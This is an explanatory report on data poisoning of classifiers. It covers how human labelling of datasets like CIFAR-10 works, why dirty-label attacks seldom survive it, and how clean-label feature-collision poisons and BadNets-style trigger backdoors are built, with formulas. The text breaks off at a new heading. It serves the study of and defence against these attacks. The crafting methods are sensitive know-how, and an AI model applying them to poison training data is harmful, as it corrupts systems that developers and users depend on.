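# Data poisoning under human labelling: why realistic attacks need correctly labelled examples, and how they are built

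## How labelled training data are made and where an attacker can act

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. The attacker adds or alters examples in the training pool, which is all the examples developers have gathered for training, from both trusted and untrusted sources. Each planted example is called a poison. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

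Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph or an email and output one class from a fixed list. Developers give a training algorithm many inputs, each with a label naming its class, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, θ) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Formally, for n examples with inputs x and labels y, it looks for

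$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

where L, the loss, is large when the model's output disagrees with the label. Nothing in the sum records who contributed an example. And examples don't all pull equally hard. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that with the usual loss functions an example the model currently gets wrong moves the parameters more than one it gets right, so a few awkward examples can matter out of proportion to their number.

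### From a web page to a classifier

Most poisoning experiments run on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures drawn from a larger collection of web images. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how that collection was made. Krizhevsky's colleagues at MIT and NYU searched Google, Flickr, Altavista and other engines for every non-abstract English noun in the lexical database WordNet, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each. A photograph of a frigate posted on a web page could therefore enter the collection under the search term "frigate". The collectors dropped exact duplicates and pictures that were mostly white, shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels, and after six months had 80 million images under 79,000 search terms.

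At this point the picture's only label is its search term, which Krizhevsky considered extremely unreliable. Next comes the labelling check, in which a person assigns a label to an example or confirms the one it came with. Krizhevsky paid students to do this. Each student took one class, such as "ship", looked through all the pictures found under that word or a narrower one ("cargo ship", "ocean liner", "frigate"), and rejected any that did not belong. The class name had to be one of the likeliest answers to the question "What is in this picture?" Students rejected line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, but accepted odd viewpoints if they could still identify the object. They were instructed that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out. They earned an hourly wage, so they had no reason to hurry, and Krizhevsky's team then verified every label.

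The remaining pictures make up CIFAR-10, named after its funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to Krizhevsky's web page for the dataset, it contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Of these, 50,000 are for training, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 are for testing. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels.

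Training is the last stage. A developer may train a network from scratch, starting from random parameter values. Or the developer may use transfer learning, which means taking a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset, freezing most of it, and training only the final layer on the new pool. Companies with little data of their own often do this.

Few data pools get as much human attention as CIFAR-10 did. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites Open Images, with about 9 million examples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million, as datasets too large to vet properly. It adds that many developers collect whatever reaches their systems (emails, uploaded files, profiles, advertisements) with nothing to keep malicious contributors out.

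The obvious place for an outsider to act is the start of the path, where the data are collected. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) suggests leaving a poisoned image online until a data-collecting bot picks it up, or getting messages into a spam filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation. An attacker can also buy expired web domains that some very large image sets still index. According to *SAGE* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of a set such as LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

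### Four ways an example gets its label

An attacker who owns the web page controls the image. Whether they also control its label depends on how the pool is labelled, which can happen in four ways.

The contributor may supply the label, for example by uploading a picture with a tag or publishing a labelled dataset. The developer then uses these pairs of inputs and labels unchanged, so an attacker who contributes data chooses both the input and the label.

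For CIFAR-10, students decided whether to keep each image by checking the label it already had. The student checking ships would have discarded an airplane picture found under the search term "frigate", not moved it to the airplane class. In other projects, annotators see an unlabelled picture and assign the class themselves. The difference matters little to an attacker, because in both cases a poisoned image enters the training data only with a label that a person thought was right for its content.

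An external process can label the data instead of a person. In malware detection, this is usually antivirus software. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled 3.2 million files using the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products, counting a file as benign if none flagged it and as malicious if at least five unrelated products did.

Finally, some training data have no labels. Krizhevsky also trained a network on about 2 million unlabelled tiny images to learn general visual features, then used those features to do better on the labelled classes. Nobody has to look at such images, and the full collection of 80 million is too large to check by hand. The UCI Machine Learning Repository now lists that collection as retracted, because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive material.

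Papers on poisoning distinguish dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples have labels that do not match their content, from clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has the label that a human reviewer would give it. Some authors call clean-label attacks "label-consistent".

### Poisoning, evasion and what the attacker wants

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input before the finished model classifies it. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a stop sign to make a car's camera misread it. Shafahi and colleagues describe cases where evasion doesn't help. A retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails cannot edit those emails, and someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify a person at a staffed security desk may be unable to alter the image it receives. Both could still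 try to influence what the system learns in training.

A poisoner can have one of three aims. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs, called the target examples, without altering those inputs. The retailer's attack would be targeted if it were meant to change the model's answer on one particular email.

A backdoor attack makes the model give the answer the attacker chose on any input that carries a trigger, which may be a pattern, an object, a word or a style. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. The attacker has to act twice, planting poisons before training and presenting the trigger afterwards. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the attack.

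The remaining aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. The 2008 attack on spam filters did this with spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start blocking legitimate mail too. Developers can see the damage from such attacks in their routine performance figures. Turner and colleagues also note that these attacks tend to work only on simple models, since a large network can memorise odd examples without getting worse on the rest. Targeted and backdoor attacks are therefore the bigger worry for anyone training a modern network.

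This report uses "attacker's class" for the class that the attacker wants the model to output. Papers on targeted attacks call it the "base class" and often use "target class" for the true class of the target example, but papers on backdoors use "target class" for the attacker's class.

### Four terms from the experiments

A neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each computing a new list of numbers from the previous one. Feature space is the representation at the layer just before the output, where the network separates the classes. In one network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, it consists of 2,048 numbers per image. A green frog on a leaf and a brown frog on gravel have few pixel values in common, but a well-trained network places them close together in feature space. A small, carefully computed change to the pixels can also move an image far in feature space while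 a person still sees the same frog, and much of clean-label poisoning depends on this effect.

The attacker needs a network to compute such a change, and will rarely have the victim's. Instead, they can train or download a surrogate model to stand in for it, such as a public image classifier of roughly the right kind. This substitution can greatly reduce the attack's success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created three attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers and got success rates of 92%, 88% and 69%. All three fell below 20% when the victim's architecture differed from the one used to craft the poisons.

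The perturbation budget limits how far a poison may differ from the original image. If δ is the list of changes to the individual values, there are two common ways to measure it:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The left-hand measure limits the change to each pixel. Schwarzschild and colleagues set this limit at 8 out of 255 in their benchmark, so a colour value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The right-hand measure, the L2 norm, limits the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Turner and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 300. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is between 5 and 6 levels each, but it is also enough to move a single value from 0 to 255, which the per-pixel limit forbids. Both limits only approximate what a person would notice. Schwarzschild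 and colleagues found that some attacks published as "clean-label" allowed such large changes that the poisoned images were visibly damaged, and in one case a cat was no longer recognisable.

Attack success rate means slightly different things for different aims. For a backdoor it is the share of triggered test inputs, leaving out those that belong to the attacker's class anyway, to which the model gives the attacker's answer:

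$$\Pr\left[\,f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{attacker}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{attacker}}\,\right]$$

where T adds the trigger to an input. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside any given class, so if 4,500 of them come out as the attacker's class once the trigger is on, the rate is 50%. A targeted attack either works on its target or doesn't, and the rate is a share of repeated trials, each with a new target and a newly trained model. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials in one experiment but only 30 in others, and a later paper on targeted attacks ran 50 per experiment. Numbers that small make for wide error bars. Even with the 100 that Schwarzschild and colleagues chose, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

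### Counting the poisons

The poisoning rate is the share of the training pool that is poisoned, but some papers count the share of a single class, and the two figures can be far apart. In clean-label attacks the poisons normally all belong to the attacker's class, since that is the label they have to carry honestly. So Turner and colleagues report rates within that class. Here are the numbers of poisons they tried on CIFAR-10, counted both ways:

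| Poisons | Share of one class (5,000 images) | Share of the training pool (50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

The same 300 poisoned images may be reported as 6% in one paper and 0.6% in another, because the percentages are taken of different totals. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the pool, success rates also changed, with no consistent trend across attacks. It therefore helps to know both the number of poisons and the size of the pool.

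### Which of these steps does the attacker control?

Every poisoning experiment has a threat model that sets out what the attacker can change, and these models differ a great deal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change labels, inputs or both, and puts most backdoor attacks under "both". *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) still assumes an attacker of this kind, who takes a fraction of a public dataset, adds a trigger to each image and sets each label to the attacker's class, with no access to the victim's training procedure or network. The attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) can flip labels but cannot change inputs.

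Clean-label work assumes that the attacker cannot control the labels, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues list as the "label limit", but it often gives the attacker other advantages. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), the attacker may add only imperceptible changes to correctly labelled images, yet knows the clean training data, the victim's architecture and the training scheme. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a defender should measure the strongest possible threat, and acknowledges that attacks through surrogate models do much worse. A threat model can thus be realistic about labels and quite unrealistic about knowledge, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was assumed to control and know.

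The owner of the web page controls the pixels of the frigate image and perhaps the words around it, which influence the search term. The student decides whether "ship" is right, and the developer decides how to train. An attacker who needs a frigate to enter the pool labelled as a frog has to get that label past the student, which is the basic objection to attacks in which the attacker sets the labels.

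## Why attacks that set their own labels are unrealistic where people check the data

Much of the early work on poisoning includes no person who looks at the data, as the student who sorted ships did. The oldest formal model dates from 1985, when Leslie Valiant described a learner whose training examples arrive one at a time, and an adversary who, with a fixed probability p, may replace each example with anything, label included. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that such an adversary can defeat PAC learning ("probably approximately correct" learning, a guarantee that a learner with enough examples will very likely make few errors). Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) point out in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* that this proof relies heavily on wrong labels. The adversary assigns them at just the rate that makes examples of one rule look like examples of another, so no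 learner can tell which rule is true. In a task with two classes, an adversary who gets half of the examples and flips the label on each leaves a pool in which any label is right half the time, so no learner can learn anything from it.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, gave their attacker the same freedom and built a working attack. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The attacker copies an example from the class they want to damage, flips its label, and then adjusts its content so that the retrained classifier does as badly as possible:

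$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here x_c is the poison, and f with the subscript x_c is the classifier trained on the pool including the poison. The sum runs over m examples the attacker collected separately, with labels y_k of +1 or −1. At each step, the attacker computes which direction of moving the poison raises the sum fastest, moves the poison slightly that way, and retrains the classifier, stopping when the sum no longer grows.

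Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. In their example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error from flipping the label alone. The attack also made the images look somewhat more like their false labels, although its formula does not require this. For example, the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1.

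Biggio and colleagues themselves called their attack's reliance on controlling the labels "an important practical limitation". They gave the example of a spam filter whose labels come from its users. An attacker can send any message but cannot guarantee how the recipient will label it.

### BadNets, where the attacker does the training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. The attacker in the paper is the company that trains the network. A user without the necessary hardware sends a network design to a cloud service and gets back trained parameters. The user measures accuracy on a validation set that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the network if the accuracy is high enough.

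In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the trainer copies some training images, adds a trigger, gives the copies the label the attack requires, and trains on the enlarged pool. For handwritten digits, they used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the user's validation set would not have revealed the attack.

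They repeated the attack on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger and labelling stop signs that carried it as speed limits. The resulting network read 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned images. It also misread a real stop sign near their office, with a Post-it note stuck on it, at 95% confidence.

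Anybody who looked at these poisons would see stop signs labelled "speed limit". That doesn't matter in the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, because the trainer makes the poisons after any labelling check and the user sees only the finished parameters. Their assumption about labels is realistic in that scenario, but it became a problem when other researchers applied the method to the ordinary poisoning setting, in which an outsider only contributes data to a pool that somebody else manages.

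### Spam, an early exception

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that doesn't require control over labels. The attacker can write any message body, but every attack message enters the training data as spam. A victim who labels the mail by hand would also mark these messages as spam, "because they genuinely are spam". The attack therefore meets the definition of a clean-label attack, a term that became common ten years later.

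It works because of how the filter, a program called SpamBayes, scores words. For each word w it computes

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where s_w is the share of spam messages that contain w and h_w is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the pool has 5,000 of each kind and a word occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. Now add 101 spam messages that all contain the word, and the score jumps to about 0.91. The filter smooths these scores and combines those of the most telling words, so a legitimate message full of such words starts to look like spam. Nelson and colleagues put whole dictionaries into their messages. With 101 of them in a pool of 10,000, they judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. A narrower version aimed at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. In a pool of 5,000 messages with 300 attack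 messages, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the verdict on 60% of the 20 targets.

This attack doesn't solve the labelling problem in general, for two reasons. First, the honest label happens to be the one the attacker wants, so the attack can only make the filter block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues note that attack messages labelled "legitimate" could also get spam into the inbox. Second, the filter scores each word separately, so a word's score moves towards spam regardless of the words around it.

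An email that contains a dictionary looks abnormal even when its label is correct. When attack messages made up 2% of the pool, one version of the attack contributed 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. Nelson and colleagues left aside the possibility that a user might inspect the training data and remove such messages.

### The objection

Shafahi and colleagues turned the concession in the 2012 paper into an argument against most of the earlier work. It runs roughly as follows:

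1. A dirty-label poison does its damage through the contradiction between its content and its label.
2. Where people check the data, they label each example "as it appears to the eye".
3. A poison that reaches them therefore either leaves the pool or stays in it with its true label.
4. Without the contradiction, the poison no longer does what the attacker designed it to do.

The third step holds whether reviewers reject a mislabelled image, as the CIFAR-10 students did, or correct its label. Correcting the label may be worse for the attacker, because a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "stop" teaches the network to ignore the square.

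Shafahi and colleagues extend the argument to labels from an external process, with antivirus verdicts as their example. An attacker can't declare a malicious file harmless if the developer takes the label from somebody else's scanner. The second step of the argument needs rewording here, since scanners judge files by signatures and behaviour rather than appearance, but the attacker still doesn't choose the label.

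The fourth step is an empirical claim, because a network might have learned to associate the trigger with the attacker's class even from correctly labelled examples. Turner and colleagues tested this by restricting the BadNets attack to images that already belonged to the attacker's class, and found it largely ineffective.

Shafahi and colleagues also object to label control for a reason that holds even if nobody checks the data. An attacker who controls labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by adding the target example to the training data with the wrong label. The network overfits, memorising the example and its label, and repeats that label when it sees the same input later. A successful targeted attack in an experiment that allows label control therefore shows little more than that networks can memorise.

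This complaint is strongest where the attacker has the exact input in advance, as a retailer might have the text of a competitor's newsletter. It is weaker for face recognition at a staffed desk, because the camera takes a new photograph each time and memorising an old one may not be enough. It hardly applies to backdoors, which have to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. For backdoors, the argument against letting the attacker set labels depends on people checking those labels.

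### How easily a filter exposes wrong labels

A reviewer who has to look through 50,000 images may miss a hundred bad ones, but a simple filter can narrow the search. Turner and colleagues tested one on a pool of 50,000 images that included 100 BadNets-style poisons, each with the trigger added and the label changed to the attacker's class. They trained a classifier on a trusted set of 1,024 images, which the defender believes to be clean, and used it to compute the loss on every image in the pool. The loss is high when the classifier gives the image's label a low probability. They then inspected by hand the 300 images with the highest loss and found about 20 poisons, visibly mislabelled.

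A random sample of 300 images would have contained 0.6 poisons on average, so the ranking concentrated them more than thirtyfold. In an earlier draft, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used an equivalent ranking, by the probability the classifier gave each image's label, and found that this probability was near zero for most poisons. About 280 of the 300 images were not poisons, so many honest images must have scored about as badly, as one would expect with a classifier trained on so few examples.

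The filter is poor at cleaning the pool, because a developer who deleted the 20 poisons would still train on the other 80. It works better as an alarm, since 20 images labelled "bird" that plainly show something else, all with the same pattern in the corner, should make anyone look further. But Turner and colleagues inspected the images themselves and knew what they were looking for, and people who expect no attack may do worse. They also assume that somebody would look at the outliers. The draft calls this natural in security-critical applications, which seems fair for a bank or a carmaker but less so for a hobbyist.

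The test does show that a wrong label leaves a statistical trace as well as a visible one. Turner and colleagues grant that a filter may also flag correctly labelled poisons as outliers. But a person who inspects such a poison finds nothing wrong with its label, so the attack can survive.

### What correct labels take away, in theory

Mahloujifar and colleagues studied a version of Valiant's adversary that cannot use wrong labels. In their model, called p-tampering, the attacker gains control of each training example independently with probability p, and can replace it with any correctly labelled example that could have come from the same source. The attacker can, for instance, use the same example repeatedly. They know the earlier examples but not the later ones. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* calls such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that the example arose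 naturally. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Austrin and colleagues first studied p-tampering in a security context in 2014.

The results assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that some rule available to the learner labels every example correctly. Under that assumption, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that if a problem is learnable in the ordinary sense by picking any rule that fits all the data, it stays learnable under p-tampering for any p below 1. The guarantee shrinks to roughly what the untouched examples alone would give. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.3, the learner does at least as well as with 6,500 clean ones, apart from a negligible chance of failure. A correctly labelled poison cannot contradict the true rule, so the true rule always remains a candidate, and the untouched examples still eliminate the bad candidates. An attacker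 limited to correct labels therefore cannot ruin overall accuracy in this setting, whereas Valiant's adversary could.

The protection depends on the attacker not choosing which examples to replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues also considered an attacker who sees each example before deciding whether to replace it, and who may replace up to a share p of them. Suppose p = 0.1, there are 20 equally common inputs, and the two possible labelling rules differ only on input 20. Whenever the attacker sees input 20, they swap it for a correctly labelled copy of input 19. This replaces about 5% of the pool, well under the 10% limit. Every label in the pool is correct, but the learner never sees input 20 and has to guess its label, so its average error stays at about 2.5% however much data arrives.

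For targeted attacks the same authors obtained a different result. Suppose that over random draws of the training pool a learner gets a certain input wrong with probability μ. For a classifier trained by a deterministic procedure, a p-tampering attacker can raise that probability to about

$$\frac{\mu}{1 - p\,(1-\mu)}$$

With μ = 10%, this gives 11% for p = 10% and 18% for p = 50%. The gain is modest, and it is zero if the learner never got the input wrong before the attack. But the result holds against every learner, including those whose overall accuracy the attacker cannot affect.

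An attacker who can choose the examples is much stronger. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) cites later results in which the attacker raises any non-negligible chance of failure on one input to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples (up to logarithmic factors) with other correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 examples, √m is about 224.

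Blum and colleagues studied an attacker closer to the owner of a web page, who can add examples but cannot change or remove anybody else's. This attacker knows the whole pool and the target example, and can add any number of correctly labelled examples. Overall error again stays low for any learner that fits the data. Blum and colleagues instead measure the attackable rate, the share of test inputs on which some set of correctly labelled additions would make the learner wrong.

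One of the paper's examples shows that a learner can have a low error rate and still be attackable on almost every input. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label is always "negative", and the learner must find an interval of positives, which may be empty. It picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. If the training data is 999 evenly spaced negatives, which leave 1,000 equal gaps, the learner calls one gap positive and is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. To make it misclassify a particular number, the attacker adds a negative in the middle of every gap except the one containing that number. These additions are all correctly labelled and the error rate stays at 0.1%, but the learner now calls the target's gap positive. This works for every number outside the training data. A learner that picks the shortest interval covering the known positives fits the data equally well,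 and attacks cause it no errors that it wouldn't have made anyway.

Not every problem has such a safe learner. Blum and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, which divide the space with a flat boundary, no algorithm can guarantee a low attackable rate in two or more dimensions. In their three-dimensional proof, all the honest data is labelled positive and lies on the circle where the true boundary cuts a sphere. The attacker adds correctly labelled negative points from a mirror-image circle that touches the first one at the target. The learner cannot tell which circle marks the real boundary, so it gets the target wrong half the time.

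If the data keep a minimum distance, or margin, from the boundary, a guarantee becomes possible, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension. For the support vector machine this holds even against a single poison. The bound says that some data with n features and a margin of 1/8 leave the expected attackable rate above ε whenever the pool is smaller than

$$\frac{e^{\,n/128}}{768\,\varepsilon}$$

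With ε = 5% and the 2,048 features of the network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, that comes to about 231,000 examples. This is a worst case, and real data may require far fewer. Still, transfer learning trains this sort of linear layer, often on a few thousand examples.

A limit on the number of poisons helps more. To defend against at most t correctly labelled additions, Blum and colleagues split the pool at random into 10t + 1 blocks, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. The poisons can reach at most t blocks, so the majority can be wrong only if at least 4t + 1 classifiers trained only on clean data are also wrong. This defence needs a pool that grows almost in proportion to t.

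These proofs assume that a rule fixes the correct label of every possible input. Blum and colleagues say they limited their work to this case because it is unclear what "clean-label" should mean without such a rule. Human annotators have no such rule for a blurred photograph that might show a dog or a cat, so an attacker who can find ambiguous inputs has options that the theorems don't cover. The p-tampering model also limits the attacker to examples that the original source could have produced, which seems to rule out a frog photograph with carefully computed pixel changes.

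### What the objection depends on

Vassilev and colleagues have since made the restriction part of the standard vocabulary. Their NIST taxonomy lists "label limit" as one of six attacker capabilities, "relevant to restrict adversarial control over the labels of training samples in supervised learning". They call attacks that do assume label control "regular" poisoning. The label limit is an odd item in the list because it restricts the attacker, while the other five are things an attacker can do, such as control the training data or send queries to the model. The definition also does not specify who imposes the limit.

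Attacks that set their own labels are unrealistic only if an honest person or an independent process checks each example after the attacker's last chance to change its label. An employee who can edit the label file after annotation can override the annotators' decisions. A dishonest annotator can assign wrong labels directly, because the annotator is the person meant to check them. A company that sells labelled data controls both the inputs and the labels, so if the buyer trains on them directly, an attacker inside the company can use even the crudest dirty-label attack. If the buyer has the data relabelled, these attacks become unrealistic again.

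Models that keep learning in use are also exposed, because no one reviews the new data before training. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) names classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during operation as possible targets, especially when the retraining is unsupervised or only partly supervised.

Partial checks can miss mislabelled poisons. Suppose a developer checks a random 1% of a pool of 50,000 examples, 100 of which are mislabelled poisons. The chance that the sample contains none of them is more than a third. If one does turn up, the developer may well take it for an ordinary labelling mistake, since large datasets contain many. The objection that these attacks are unrealistic is therefore strongest for small, carefully curated pools like CIFAR-10, and weakens as the pool grows and a smaller share of it is checked.

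A developer can check every label and still inherit a backdoor from a downloaded network. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The Swedish labels were all correct, so checking them could not have revealed the backdoor.

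## Targeted attacks that use correctly labelled examples

Even if label checks keep mislabelled images out of the training set, an attacker can still add a correctly labelled picture of a frog and choose every pixel of it. The person checking labels judges the picture, but the network's last layer receives only the features that earlier layers compute from it. Shafahi and colleagues exploited this difference by looking for a picture that a person would call a frog but whose features almost match those of one particular airplane.

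### Feature collision

The attacker starts with a target example t, the airplane photograph that the finished model should call a frog, and a base image b, an ordinary frog. If f(x) stands for the features of an image x, the poison is

$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The term with f pulls the poison towards the airplane in feature space. The term with β keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the frog, so that a reviewer still labels it "frog". A larger β makes the changes to the image less visible.

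To find p, the attacker begins at b and alternates two moves. One is a small gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's. The other averages the result with the original frog:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

Here x̂ is the image after the gradient step and λ is the step size. If λβ = 0.1, the second step moves every pixel one eleventh of the way back to its original value. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the two steps 1,000 times in one experiment and 12,000 times in another.

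Small changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a feature multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (scaled to run from 0 to 1) by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If the attacker raises every value that has a +1 by 2/255 and lowers every value that has a −1 by the same amount, the feature moves by 3,072 × 2/255, or about 24. With randomly placed signs, two unrelated photographs whose pixels typically differ by 0.3 would differ on this feature by only about 0.3 × √3,072, or 17. So a change that nobody would notice moves the feature further than swapping the photograph for a different one would. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move it by about 0.4. Real features are more complicated, but the gradient still gives the attacker the useful direction for each pixel.

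An example with two features, x and y, shows what the poison then does to the classifier. Frogs are the attacker's class. The training pool has frogs at (0, 0) and (0, 3) and airplanes at (10, 0) and (10, −1), and the target, an airplane that is not in the pool, lies at (10, 2.8). The rule "frog if x is below 5" fits the pool and gets the target right. Now the attacker adds a poison at (10, 3), which a reviewer has correctly labelled "frog". The old rule gets this image wrong, so training has to find another one. One that works is "frog if y − 0.15x is above −0.75":

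| Point | Label in the pool | y − 0.15x | New rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | frog | 0 | frog |
| (0, 3) | frog | 3 | frog |
| (10, 0) | airplane | −1.5 | airplane |
| (10, −1) | airplane | −2.5 | airplane |
| (10, 3), the poison | frog | 1.5 | frog |
| (10, 2.8), the target | not in the pool | 1.3 | frog |

The new rule fits all five training points and misclassifies the target. A straight line could fit the five points and still classify the target as an airplane, but it would have to pass between 2.8 and 3 at x = 10, and nothing in the training data favours a line through so narrow a gap. The gap narrows as the poison gets closer to the target.

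The tilted line would also misclassify any airplane at (10, 2) as a frog, but the example exaggerates such side effects. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, which gives its decision boundary much more room to shift near the target without changing how other images are classified.

### From 57% to 100% with frozen features

Koh and Liang (2017) had tried a similar attack before Shafahi and colleagues. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, they made invisible changes to training photographs of dogs and fish. An influence function estimates how a small change to one training example would change the model's prediction on a given test image, so an attacker can also use it to choose how to change the pixels. The victim used Inception, a public image network, with every layer frozen except the last. Altering one training photograph flipped the prediction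 on 57% of 591 test images, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task, with 900 dogs and 900 fish from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They added one feature-collision poison and retrained the last layer, repeating this with each of 1,099 test images as the target. The network classified the target as the attacker's class every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change to 2/255 per pixel. On average, the poison rotated the boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees.

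Two conditions explain why the result was so clean. First, the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could always fit every image, including the poison. With many more images than weights, it might have misclassified some of them, possibly including the poison. Second, the attacker knew f exactly, which is a fair assumption when the victim downloads a well-known public network but a poor one otherwise.

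### Why retraining undoes a single poison

If the victim trains all the layers, f itself changes. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, which they trained for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with one poison frog included. At the start, the poison and the target airplane had nearly the same features. By the end, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, the target's were still among those of the airplanes, and the boundary between the classes had barely moved.

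The poison exploits a flaw in the early layers, which respond to a pattern of tiny pixel changes as if it were an airplane. Training on this image with its correct label, frog, adjusts the early layers until the pattern no longer has that effect. In the two-feature example, the poison would move from (10, 3) back towards (0, 3), and the old rule would fit every example again. Shafahi and colleagues compare the effect to adversarial training, a defence in which developers train on manipulated images with their correct labels.

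They needed three things to get around this. The attacker still optimises each poison with the formula above, but makes many of them, each from a different frog, so that no single correction removes them all. And before optimising, the attacker blends a faint copy of the target into each base image:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

With γ = 0.3, every poison contains some of the airplane, and training the early layers doesn't remove that as easily as it removes a pattern of tiny changes. The target therefore moves with the poisons in feature space, towards the frogs. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues left out any one of the three ingredients.

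The blending makes the poisons easier to see. At 30% opacity, a frog pixel with a value of 50 becomes 95 where the target's value is 200. That is a change of 45 levels, while later benchmarks allowed at most 8. Shafahi and colleagues judged that the overlay was often hard to recognise at 30% opacity in such small images but noticeable at 50%, and that dogs with a bird blended in looked cleaner than frogs with an airplane. They argue that a reviewer who doesn't know the target, and doesn't see the poisons side by side, would probably accept them, but they base this on their own impression of the images and did not test it with reviewers. For larger photographs they suggest subtler changes, such as adding an airplane flying in the background of a frog picture, which a person might find entirely natural.

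### Surrounding the target

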